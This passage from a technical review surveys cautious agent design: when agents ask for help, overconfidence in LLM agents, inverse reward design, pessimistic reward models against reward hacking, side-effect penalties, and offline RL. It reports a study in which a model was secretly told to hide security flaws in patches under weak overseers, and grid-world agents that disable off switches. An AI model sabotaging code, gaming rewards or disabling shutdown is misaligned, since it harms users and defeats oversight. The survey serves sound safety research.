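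These scores measure net reward, not how often catastrophes happen. An agent that asks for help at random on 30 per cent of steps may collect a lot of reward, but if a single step is fatal without help, it fails to ask on that step 70 per cent of the time. Random asking is therefore not a safeguard, even though its success reflects badly on the other methods.

### How often deployed agents stop to ask

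Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence from ordinary use of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

In a second sample of completed turns, the agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21 per cent, to clarify a vague request in 13 per cent, to get credentials or access in 12 per cent, and to get approval before acting in 11 per cent. Only the last reason closely resembles deferring because an action might be dangerous. None of these five common reasons is that the situation was unlike anything the agent had met before.

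Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Claude also produced the classifications, and privacy limits prevented people from checking the underlying conversations. The figures show that a deployed agent stops to ask more often when work is complicated, but complicated work isn't necessarily unfamiliar or dangerous.

The harm from missing a dangerous moment depends partly on how often actions are irreversible. Among nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's public interface, 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, and 73 per cent appeared to have some human involvement. New Claude Code users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users interrupt it more often, which can correct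 a course of action but cannot undo an irreversible step.

### Whether confidence falls when it should

An agent that decides for itself when to stop needs to know when it is likely to fail. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 100 software-repair tasks and asked separate copies of each model to estimate the chance of success. Some copies estimated it before the work began, some during the work, and some after reading the finished repair.

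We can measure whether the estimates carried information by checking how often a randomly chosen successful attempt had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would pick out the success half the time.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | Success ranked higher, estimate before | Success ranked higher, estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
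| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

Seeing the finished work seems to have made the estimates less informative, perhaps because a plausible-looking repair is reassuring. With only 100 tasks, though, the differences could be due to chance. During the work, confidence fell in 97 per cent of Claude's attempts and 71 per cent of GPT's. These drops were little use as a warning because they occurred in both successful and failed attempts, and Claude's confidence fell slightly more in attempts that succeeded.

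Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The share of failed repairs given an estimate of at least 70 per cent fell from 72 to 45 per cent. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failures than for successes, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT's fell about equally for both, so a fixed downward correction would have worked just as well. Taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work, a small-scale version of pessimism, also brought GPT's and Claude's estimates closer to their real success rates.

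On 87 per cent of tasks, the three models agreed before starting about whether the attempt would pass, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct. Designs that treat disagreement between models as a sign of danger, such as the collection of separately trained models that Cohen and colleagues suggested, could therefore miss a danger when the models all make the same mistake.

Better decision rules would not fix this, according to an experiment by Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. They offered language models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that each model could solve about half, so a model that accepted every contract would break even on average. The models decided roughly rationally given their own estimates of success, but every model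 overestimated its chances. After seeing its failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made a profit, whereas GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made almost no profit.

Barkan and colleagues found that most models did better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. During longer tasks, however, the Claude Sonnet models in their study grew more overconfident as they worked, which differs from what Kaddour and colleagues found. The two studies used different models, tasks and ways of asking, so doubt that appears in one setting may not appear in another. Both predate the models released later in 2026, and Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve rapidly.

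Neither study measures unfamiliarity directly. The household robot might fail at folding a fitted sheet, which it has tried a thousand times, and succeed at opening a kind of cupboard it has never seen. A direct test would have to vary how unfamiliar a task is while keeping its difficulty the same, which requires detailed knowledge of the model's training data. The evidence that confidence tracks unfamiliarity in current language models is weak and indirect, and the CoinRun results show that an agent can miss the one new thing that matters.

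### Testing for hazards that nobody foresaw

Somebody has to choose the hazards in a test. For each ToolEmu task, the benchmark's designers wrote down what the instructions leave out and which actions would be risky, and the simulator uses these notes to create difficult situations. Such a test can show that an agent recognises dangers without a specific warning, but not that it would recognise dangers its designers and testers have all overlooked. A language model may also recognise many of the test's hazards from its training text, because people write about the dangers they know.

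Researchers can at least keep the safeguard separate from the test. Bonagiri and colleagues had a researcher who knew nothing about ToolEmu write their strict instructions, so the instructions were not tailored to its hazards. Danesh and colleagues kept the expert and the test conditions out of training, but they still used one fact about those conditions, which was how badly the unaided agent performed in them. They also left out environments where they could not imitate the change in conditions closely enough to choose a policy, and an unforeseen change would be the hardest to imitate.

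Another way to test an agent is to specify a harmful outcome but not how the agent might reach it. Saunders and colleagues did this in Road Runner, where the agent found a way to die that the Blocker missed. Such tests can reveal new routes to a known harm, but they would still not detect a harm that nobody scores.

Failures in such tests are more informative than successes. One misplaced coin in CoinRun was enough to show that an alarm could not work. But if an agent handled all 144 ToolEmu tasks safely, its failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The result would set no limit on its failure rate for hazards unlike those in the benchmark.

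## Distrusting the written objective: uncertain rewards and penalties for side effects

A reward function gives arbitrary values to outcomes its designers didn't foresee. Designers can allow for this in two ways. They can have the agent infer which other reward functions they might have meant and avoid actions that score badly under any plausible one. Or they can let the agent pursue the written reward but penalise it for changing the world too much, so that they can still correct the reward before anything irreparable happens.

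### Reading a reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so she rewards the robot for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. The real terrain also contains lava, which her reward function leaves out, so a robot that optimizes the function as written drives straight through the lava.

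They propose that the robot treat Alice's function, the *proxy*, as evidence about her true reward. The key assumption is that Alice is more likely to write a proxy if it produces good behaviour in the environment she has in mind:

probability of writing a proxy ∝ exp(b × true reward of the behaviour it produces in the design environment)

The number b measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives each possible true reward a posterior probability.

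Suppose Alice can write only "prefer dirt" or "prefer grass". In the design environment, the proxy that matches her true preference leads to behaviour worth 1 to her, and the other to behaviour worth 0. If b is 3, she writes the matching proxy with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95 per cent. A robot that initially considers both preferences equally likely and then reads "prefer dirt" therefore assigns a probability of about 95 per cent to her preferring dirt.

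The robot learns nothing about lava in this way. Two possible true rewards might agree on grass and dirt, but one treats lava as harmless and the other treats it as terrible. The design environment has no lava, so the behaviour that any given proxy produces there is equally good under both rewards. Alice is therefore equally likely to have written her proxy in either case, and the ratio between the probabilities of the two rewards stays the same as in the prior. The pessimistic Bayesian agent keeps its disaster models for the same reason.

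An exact calculation would require the robot to plan for every proxy that Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give two approximations. In the first, the robot uses only a random sample of these proxies. In the second, it works out how it would behave in the design environment under Alice's proxy, pretends that she demonstrated this behaviour b times, and infers her reward from the demonstrations.

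### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A robot that maximises expected reward gains little from knowing that it is uncertain about lava, because it acts as if the average of the possible reward functions were the true one. Suppose crossing the lava is worth +1 under reward functions with a total probability of 95 per cent and −10 under the rest, while going round is worth 0.2 under all of them. The average for crossing is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, so the robot crosses. A robot that plans for the worst case goes round, because the minimum is −10 for crossing and 0.2 for going round.

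Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample reward functions from the posterior and have the robot plan for the worst one in the sample. The sample has to be large enough to include a reward function that penalises the harmful outcome. A reward function with a probability of 5 per cent has a 64 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 20 draws and a 99 per cent chance in 100 draws. One with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 100 draws.

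The robot can pick the worst-case reward function once for a whole route or separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses lava and ice, and one possible reward function scores them −10 and +1 while another scores them +1 and −10. The worst total is −9 if the same function applies to the whole route, but −20 if the robot picks the worst one at each step. The stepwise method worked substantially better in tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because, with that method, a single sampled function has to give a low reward to only one kind of terrain, not to all of them at once.

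A worst case over rewards also needs a reference point. Adding 20 to every score under one hypothesis doesn't change the best action under that hypothesis, but it may change the worst case.

| | Crossing | Going round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 1 | 0 | |
| Hypothesis B | −10 | 0 | |
| Minimum | −10 | 0 | going round |
| Hypothesis B with 20 added | 10 | 20 | |
| New minimum | 1 | 0 | crossing |

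Designers therefore have to fix some outcome that scores the same under every hypothesis. If they choose the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay there when it is very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using the robot's average behaviour in the design environment, so that the robot falls back on what Alice expected to see. They think this worked because the test maps resembled the design maps, and they think the best choice will vary with the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still lists several of these methods as alternatives.

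### The lava experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the robot on grid maps and measured how often it entered lava. The design map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while each test map was 5 per cent lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a sensor reading for lava that Alice's proxy ignored. In another, two sensors always gave matching readings on the design map, but on the test map lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. A robot that took the proxy literally could mistake lava for the target, whereas the cautious robot headed for a target that registered as one on both sensors. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava in both versions.

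The harder versions had no lava reading, only 50 raw measurements per cell. Alice built her proxy from 1,000 examples of target, dirt and grass. When she fitted a reward directly to the measurements, the cautious robot did about as well as in the simple versions. When she instead trained a classifier to label each cell as one of the three terrains and based the reward on the labels, every method did much worse. The classifier had to give lava one of the three labels, and with several lava cells on a map, it was likely to label at least one of them a target.

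So Alice doesn't have to think of lava, but the robot's description of the world has to distinguish lava from what she did think of. The approach also needs a prior that includes a reasonable approximation of her true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only rewards that are weighted sums of measurements, and they note that such a sum would probably fail if the robot saw terrain as colour values. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only a prior over the possible true rewards and a feasible way to approximate the posterior, but someone still has to choose the prior.

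A robot that avoids everything absent from the design environment also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer about such surprises, so a person must again be available to answer.

### Pessimistic reward models for language models

Developers often have people choose the better of two answers from a language model, and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This training can favor answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly, especially answers unlike any that people compared.

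One remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models and have the language model maximise the lowest of their scores, as Ebtekar and Cohen note that Coste and colleagues did. Suppose three reward models score a plain summary 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, and a padded one 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The padded summary has the higher average (0.72 against 0.65) but the lower minimum (0.3 against 0.6), so the language model learns to write the plain one.

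This works only if at least one model gives the padded summary a low score. If all three have learned from the same data that longer summaries win, they might score it 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85, and it would still win on its minimum score. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in a 2023 paper that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Shared errors also undermined the forecasts of success that Kaddour and colleagues collected.

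Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train one deliberately pessimistic reward model instead. They start from an ordinary reward model and repeat two steps:

1. For each prompt, a language model writes 64 answers, and the current reward model picks the one it scores highest.
2. They adjust the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to a reference answer, while still predicting people's choices well.

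In symbols, they look for the reward model r that minimises

(r's score for its favourite answer − r's score for the reference answer) + weight × r's error in predicting people's choices

The last term stops the reward model from giving every answer a low score. If people clearly preferred an answer in the data, a model that scored it low would predict their choices badly.

Assuming that the true reward is among the reward models considered, Xu and colleagues prove that picking answers with the resulting model is nearly as good as picking them with any other reward model, as long as the data cover the answers that the other model would pick. The bound on the difference shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, but it grows with (1 + e^R)², where rewards lie between −R and R. If the coverage coefficient is 1 and the logarithm that measures the variety of reward models is 10,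 bringing the bound down to 1 takes about 2,900 comparisons when R is 1, and 7.5 billion when R is 5. The logarithm would be much larger for a large network, so the theorem is more useful for showing what makes the bound shrink or grow than for calculating how many comparisons are needed.

The experiments trained a small language model, Pythia-1b, to summarise posts. Another language model judged how often Pythia's summaries beat human-written ones. The table gives that win rate, with the divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

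| Reward model | With a divergence penalty | Without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9) | 7.2% (193) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (12) | 40.8% (114) |

Without the penalty, training on the ordinary reward model ruined the summaries, while training on the pessimistic one produced the best result in the table. It beat the standard recipe by only 0.6 points, though, so pessimism was mostly a substitute for the penalty. Using both was overcautious. The advantage was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the pessimistic method scored 98.3 per cent, compared with 91.8 for the standard recipe and 95.0 for the best of the other methods.

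A divergence of 114 nats is many times the 10 or 20 nats at which Cohen and colleagues' agents learned to keep a student silent. When a policy moves this far from the reference policy, only the reward model protects against bad answers. That reward model had been trained only against the best of 64 samples. Picking the best of 64 makes any answer at most 64 times as likely as it was under the model that generated the samples, so the divergence from that model is at most ln 64, or 4.2 nats. The scores held up far outside that range, which is encouraging, but the evidence comes from small models on two tasks, and neither task had rare answers that would do serious harm.

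### Preserving the ability to do other things

An agent can also be careful without any hypotheses about the true reward. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, assume that designers will notice mistakes and correct the reward function. Correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the corrected function rewards, so the paper proposes *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), a method meant to preserve the agent's ability to pursue whatever goal it is given next.

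The designers give the agent some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Q(a) is the best value the agent could still achieve on it after taking action a. The agent then maximises

written reward − λ × average over the auxiliary functions of | Q(a) − Q(doing nothing) |

Suppose the household robot has to reach the laundry. It can take a shortcut by shoving a cabinet into a corner, where the cabinet would get stuck for good, or it can make a detour. The shortcut earns a reward of 1.0 and the detour 0.8. The robot's three auxiliary goals are to dust the cabinet, clean the corner and reach the window. The shortcut changes how well the robot could do on these goals by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, an average of 0.6. The detour uses some battery, which changes how well it could do on them by an average of 0.1.

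| | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.40 | −4.4 |
| Detour | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.70 | −0.1 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes the shortcut when λ is below 0.4, takes the detour when λ is between 0.4 and 8, and does nothing when λ is above 8.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designers want. A stuck cabinet or a broken vase interferes with many goals, so a few random goals are likely to include one that it affects. In one of Turner and colleagues' test environments, five random goals were enough.

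Krakovna and colleagues' older method, *relative reachability*, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had never acted. Turner and colleagues show that this is a special case of AUP in which each auxiliary goal is to be in one particular state. Unlike relative reachability, AUP compares each action with doing nothing *now* and penalises gains in ability as well as losses.

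They tested both methods and an ordinary agent in five small grid worlds, each with one hazard.

| Hazard | AUP | Relative reachability | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | avoided | avoided | caused |
| Bumping into a person | avoided | avoided | caused |
| Disabling an off switch | avoided | caused | caused |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back where it will break | avoided | caused | avoided |
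| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | avoided | avoided | avoided |

The vase is on a conveyor belt and will fall off if the robot does nothing. An agent that compares the world with one in which it never acted is penalized for as long as the vase is intact, so it rescues the vase, gets its reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt. AUP penalizes the rescue only once, which removes the incentive to undo it.

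The penalty counts gains as well as losses because of the off switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that disables the switch can pursue more goals than it otherwise could, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with AUP's two changes, so the comparison is stronger evidence for those changes than for using auxiliary goals instead of reachable states.

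The version of AUP that passed every test planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version without a model disabled the off switch, because it compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step and then disabling it. That comparison gave a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250.

### Larger environments

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain cells. Disturbing green cells in any way counted as a side effect but did not affect its reward.

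The experiments used a single auxiliary reward, which was the output of a network that learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. The table compares AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | similar |
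| Building, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

An agent with a cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, did better than AUP on side effects in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the last task, where the world changes by itself, that agent usually earned nothing.

These are useful reductions for a method given no information about green cells, but a 61 per cent cut in side effects is far from avoiding catastrophe. Turner and colleagues also point out that AUP can make serious mistakes during training. The agent acted at random for its first 100,000 steps, so in a world with traps it might never have reached the stage where the penalty applied. Its behaviour was also sensitive to λ. At 0.5, five times the default, the agent became more conservative, and at higher settings it stopped moving.

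### When doing nothing is the wrong comparison

AUP treats doing nothing as harmless. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a car on a motorway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. Designers could replace inaction with a safe fallback policy as the baseline, but that takes expert knowledge and is not always possible.

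Comparing each action with doing nothing now also removes the incentive to clean up. Suppose the robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. AUP with a model that looks ahead penalizes the robot for the vase when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the robot then closes the door, so it has no reason to close it. If the designers instead compare each action with a world in which the robot never acted, it closes the door, but it also puts the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither baseline distinguishes the clean-up people want from the clean-up they don't want.

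Some environments are so sensitive that every action has large consequences. Walking across a room, for example, may eventually change the weather. An agent that can predict these consequences expects a large penalty for every action, so it does nothing. If the designers lower λ until the agent acts, the penalty may become too weak to prevent real damage. Better prediction makes this problem worse, which is a weakness in a method meant to restrain capable agents.

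The most basic objection is that large effects can be good. Suppose gas is leaking in the house. The robot's average ability to pursue its auxiliary goals will fall to 0.1 if it does nothing and stay at 0.9 if it closes the valve. AUP counts this as a change of 0.8, which is larger than the change from wedging the cabinet in the corner. Unless the written reward mentions gas, the robot leaves the valve open. Penalising only losses would solve this, but it would also let the robot disable its off switch. Lindner and colleagues argue that a penalty works well only if it takes account of which effects are valuable, so the designers would still have to do part of the job that the penalty was supposed to spare them.

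### Setting the penalty weight during operation

In the laundry example, the robot is reckless with a λ of 0.3 and useless with a λ of 9, and designers can't always know in advance where the useful range lies. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026, adjust λ while the agent runs. They also replace the auxiliary goals with *overseers*, which can be anything that scores an action, such as smaller language models. The agent picks the action with the highest

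usefulness − λ × sum over the overseers of | score of this action − score of a safe default action |

After each step, somebody or something records a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 is a full violation. The weight then changes by

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

where α is the violation rate the designers are willing to accept and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe step lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe steps to cancel one violation, so λ stays level when one step in 20 is a violation, which is the target rate.

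Overman and Bayati prove that over the first T steps

average loss ≤ α + ((λ_max − λ_start) / η + 1) / T

where λ_max is a weight at which the agent always chooses the default action. If λ_max is 3 and λ starts at 0, the last term is 11/T. With a target of 5 per cent, the guaranteed rate is 16 per cent after 100 steps and 6.1 per cent after 1,000. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. No prior has to contain the truth, which sets the result apart from the Bayesian guarantees.

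The proof requires a default action that never causes a loss and a penalty above zero for every other action. It still holds if losses arrive late. Random errors in recording losses average out, but a systematic error, such as the judge always missing one kind of harm, can keep the true loss rate above the target.

The guarantee concerns a long-run rate of violations, and Overman and Bayati accept that it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A 5 per cent target allows about 50 violations in 1,000 steps. Setting α to zero would still allow up to 11 violations in the example, because λ rises only after a violation. A designer could start λ at λ_max, but with α at zero λ would never fall, and the agent would always take the default action.

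How high λ must be depends on the overseers. If the most useful harmful action is worth 1 more than the default and the overseers' scores for harmful actions differ from the default by at least 0.5 in total, a λ of 2 is enough. If they barely notice some hazard and the difference is 0.01, λ may need to be 100. The agent can therefore take many harmful steps that the overseers barely notice before λ is high enough to deter them, and λ rises only if the judge recognises the harm afterwards.

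### What the calibrated penalty achieved

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The minimal patch was the default. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it alongside four random files from the project.

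For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated share of issues solved, on average, by choosing at random between the thorough patch and the minimal one, with the odds set to give the same rate of flawed patches.

| Rule | Flawed patches deployed | Issues solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
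| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flawed patches stayed close to the target or below it, as the theorem predicts. But the method solved barely more issues than the random choice would have, about two more out of 300 at the 5 per cent target. The overseers apparently did little to help the agent tell flawed patches from sound ones, so it kept to its target mostly by giving up thorough work.

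A random choice needs the right odds set in advance, though, while the calibrated penalty adjusts automatically. Overman and Bayati showed this by raising the share of sabotaged patches from 20 to 80 per cent for the middle third of a run. During that period, the rate of flawed patches under the penalty was 6.1 per cent, against a target of 5 per cent. Under a majority vote of the overseers, with a threshold that also adapted, the rate was 18.2 per cent.

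The amount of reward lost varied between two text adventure games in which players can lie, steal or kill to get ahead. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a 15 per cent target cut violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent with no loss of reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, a 10 per cent target cut them from 30 to 8.2 per cent, but the agent kept only 76 per cent of the reward. A language model counted the violations in both games, so these rates leave out any harm it missed.

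Overman and Bayati also compared their method with ordinary AUP in a grid world where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In the runs they show, AUP with a fixed λ of 0.2 harmed 88 animals in summer and 19 in winter, and spent much of the winter standing still. The calibrated agent harmed 61 in summer and 55 in winter, when it visited almost twice as many cells as AUP. They consider this the right trade-off. However, the calibrated agent takes more risks in safe periods, because λ keeps falling until violations reach the target rate. With a target of 5 per cent and an η of 0.1, a thousand safe steps lower λ by 5, and reversing that would take about 53 violations. In the software experiment, Overman and Bayati kept λ from falling below zero, which limits how much leeway the agent can build up over a long safe period.

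## Learning from a fixed record: how much pessimism helps and what it costs

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a fixed record of what people or other machines did, and cannot try anything itself before deployment. The drawbacks of pessimism are easiest to measure in this setting, because researchers can train agents with different amounts of caution on the same record and compare their scores.

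### Why untested actions get overrated

Suppose the household robot learns from another robot's logs. The logs contain a lot of scrubbing, so the robot correctly estimates the value of scrubbing at 0.6. They contain nothing about ten products in the cupboard, each with a true value of 0.5. The robot's neural network still produces an estimate for each product, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1.

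None of these estimates is biased, but the robot acts on the highest of them, which averages about 0.65. It therefore prefers an untested product to scrubbing 82 per cent of the time. With a hundred products, the highest estimate averages 0.75, and the robot almost never scrubs.

A robot that could try the product would soon lower its estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that an agent with a fixed record gets no such correction. The error also spreads to earlier steps, because the value of an action includes the highest estimated value at the next step. If picking the highest estimate adds an error of 0.05 at every later step and the discount factor is 0.9, the first estimate is too high by 0.05 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 0.45.

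The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that is large where the record contains little:

pessimistic value = estimated value − penalty for thin data

If the penalty is 0.2 for the untested products and close to zero for scrubbing, a product is chosen over scrubbing only if its error is above 0.3. With ten products, the agent chooses one of them about 1.3 per cent of the time.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that agents able to collect new data usually raise uncertain estimates, rather than lower them, to encourage exploration. It also notes that lowering them makes the agent avoid poorly recorded actions even if they are good. With the same penalty, the robot would pass over a product worth 0.75 about 69 per cent of the time.

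### Earlier worst-case planning

Heger's worst-case method, which Gaskett found too pessimistic to be useful, judges each action by its worst possible outcome, however unlikely. A robot carrying a cup might drop it on any route, so the method scores every route as if the cup will break. In 2003, Gaskett tested a milder rule, which assumes that at each future step the agent will, with some probability, take the worst action instead of the best. If that probability is 10 per cent and the best and worst next actions are worth 0.9 and 0, the rule uses a value of 0.81.

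In 2005, Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui presented methods that plan for the worst case within a margin of error around the estimated transition probabilities. If the robot's estimated chance of slipping is 2 per cent and the margin is 3 percentage points, it plans for 5 per cent. Cohen and Hutter criticised this kind of method for requiring approximate knowledge of failure states. If a year of cleaning logs contains no fires, the robot cannot learn from them what its actions would lead to once a fire had started.

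Offline methods drop that assumption by distrusting an action more when the record contains less about it. The record then mainly has to cover what a good policy would do, and it doesn't need to include the failure states.

### Forms of offline pessimism

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) shows how the main offline methods correspond to different kinds of worst-case planning.

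When the agent calculates an action's value, it considers only follow-up actions that appear in the record for the next state. Ni and colleagues prove that if this calculation converges, it gives the same result as planning for the worst case over a set of world-models. These models all match the record where it has data. Everywhere else, an action can give any reward and leads to an artificial state that the agent can never leave.

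The proof considers the worst case, in which an unrecorded action gives the minimum reward, and so does every step after it. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, such an action is worth −1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …), or −100. No recorded action can be worth less, so ignoring the unrecorded actions never changes the maximum. The agent therefore treats every unrecorded action as a trap. This resembles the disaster models in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof, where reward ends after an unprecedented event, but here the pessimism applies to every untested action.

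Designers train several world-models on the same record, use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, and lower an action's estimated value where uncertainty is high. Suppose four models all predict a value close to 0.6 for scrubbing, and predict 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 for the solvent. The solvent has the higher average, 0.7, but its standard deviation is 0.16. If the designers subtract the whole standard deviation from the average, its value falls to 0.54 and the robot scrubs. If they subtract half, its value is 0.62 and the robot uses the solvent.

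One such method, MOReL, sends the agent to a heavily penalised dead end wherever the models' disagreement passes a threshold. Another, MOPO, subtracts a milder penalty from simulated rewards, based on how much randomness the models predict rather than how much they disagree. Penalising disagreement works only if the models disagree when they are wrong. They may not if they share an error, as with the reward-model ensembles described earlier.

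**Planning against the worst plausible model.** The agent picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across all world-models that fit the record closely enough. Some methods find that worst case by training an adversarial world-model alongside the policy. The approach is close to Cohen and Hutter's agent, but it limits how poorly a model can fit the record instead of using β. Fit depends only on the model's predictions in recorded situations, so in other situations the model can predict almost anything that the designers' choice of network allows.

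### Learning without a penalty

Ni and colleagues question whether any of this pessimism should be built in. Their first example has two levers, and the record covers only one of them. The known lever gives a reward of 1 on half of all presses, and the agent has 100 presses. Their world-models disagree roughly ten times as much on the unknown lever as on the known one, so if the penalty for disagreement is large enough, the agent never tries the unknown lever, however good it is.

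An agent that maximises its average reward over the world-models tries the unknown lever for a while and then settles on the better lever. Suppose it settles correctly after ten tries. If the unknown lever pays on 90 per cent of presses, the agent earns on average 40 more than the cautious agent's 50. If the unknown lever pays on 10 per cent, it earns on average 4 less. Ni and colleagues also prove that averaging beats worst-case planning by a definite margin in some cases, but they do not prove that such cases are typical.

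To apply the idea to simulated robots, they built NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian":

1. It trains 100 world-models on the record.
2. For each simulated run, it picks one model at random and keeps it throughout, starting from a point in the record.
3. It stops the run when the models disagree more than they do about anything in the record.
4. It trains a policy that remembers everything that has happened in the current run, so the deployed agent can work out which world-model fits and adapt.

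Without a penalty, overestimation has to be controlled in another way, and long simulated runs do this. An action's value is the sum of the simulated rewards plus a discounted guess about everything after the run ends, and most of the overestimation is in that guess. With a discount factor of 0.99, the guess keeps 95 per cent of its weight after 5 steps but less than 1 per cent after 500. Many earlier methods stopped within 20 steps because errors in a world-model build up, whereas NEUBAY often simulated several hundred. When Ni and colleagues made NEUBAY end runs sooner, once disagreement passed the level that 90 per cent of the record falls below, scores fell to nearly zero on 16 datasets.

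NEUBAY therefore still measures unfamiliarity, but uses it to decide when to stop trusting a simulation and not to mark down an action.

### How the scores compare

The tests used 33 datasets from two collections, D4RL and NeoRL. The tasks were running, hopping, walking, handling objects with a robotic hand and arm (Adroit), and steering a four-legged robot through a maze (AntMaze). Scores are scaled so that 0 is roughly a random policy's score and 100 an expert's.

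| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best competing average |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For Adroit and AntMaze, the last column covers only competitors that also learn a world-model. Three pessimistic methods achieved the four best averages, and NEUBAY's average is lower in every row. NEUBAY set a new best mean on seven datasets, but only three of the gains were statistically significant.

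NEUBAY's performance varied with the kind of record, which the averages don't show. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets of poor behaviour and 5 of the 7 datasets of fairly good behaviour with moderate variety, but on only 3 of the 15 datasets of fairly good behaviour with little variety. This fits the example of the levers. An agent that stays close to bad recorded behaviour does badly too. When the recorded behaviour is good but narrow, the agent has less to gain by departing from it, and the world-models have little data about what happens if it does.

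Adding a penalty to NEUBAY itself tests the effect of caution more cleanly than comparing it with other methods, which differ in many ways besides caution. The table shows NEUBAY's average score as the penalty increases.

| Tasks | None | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
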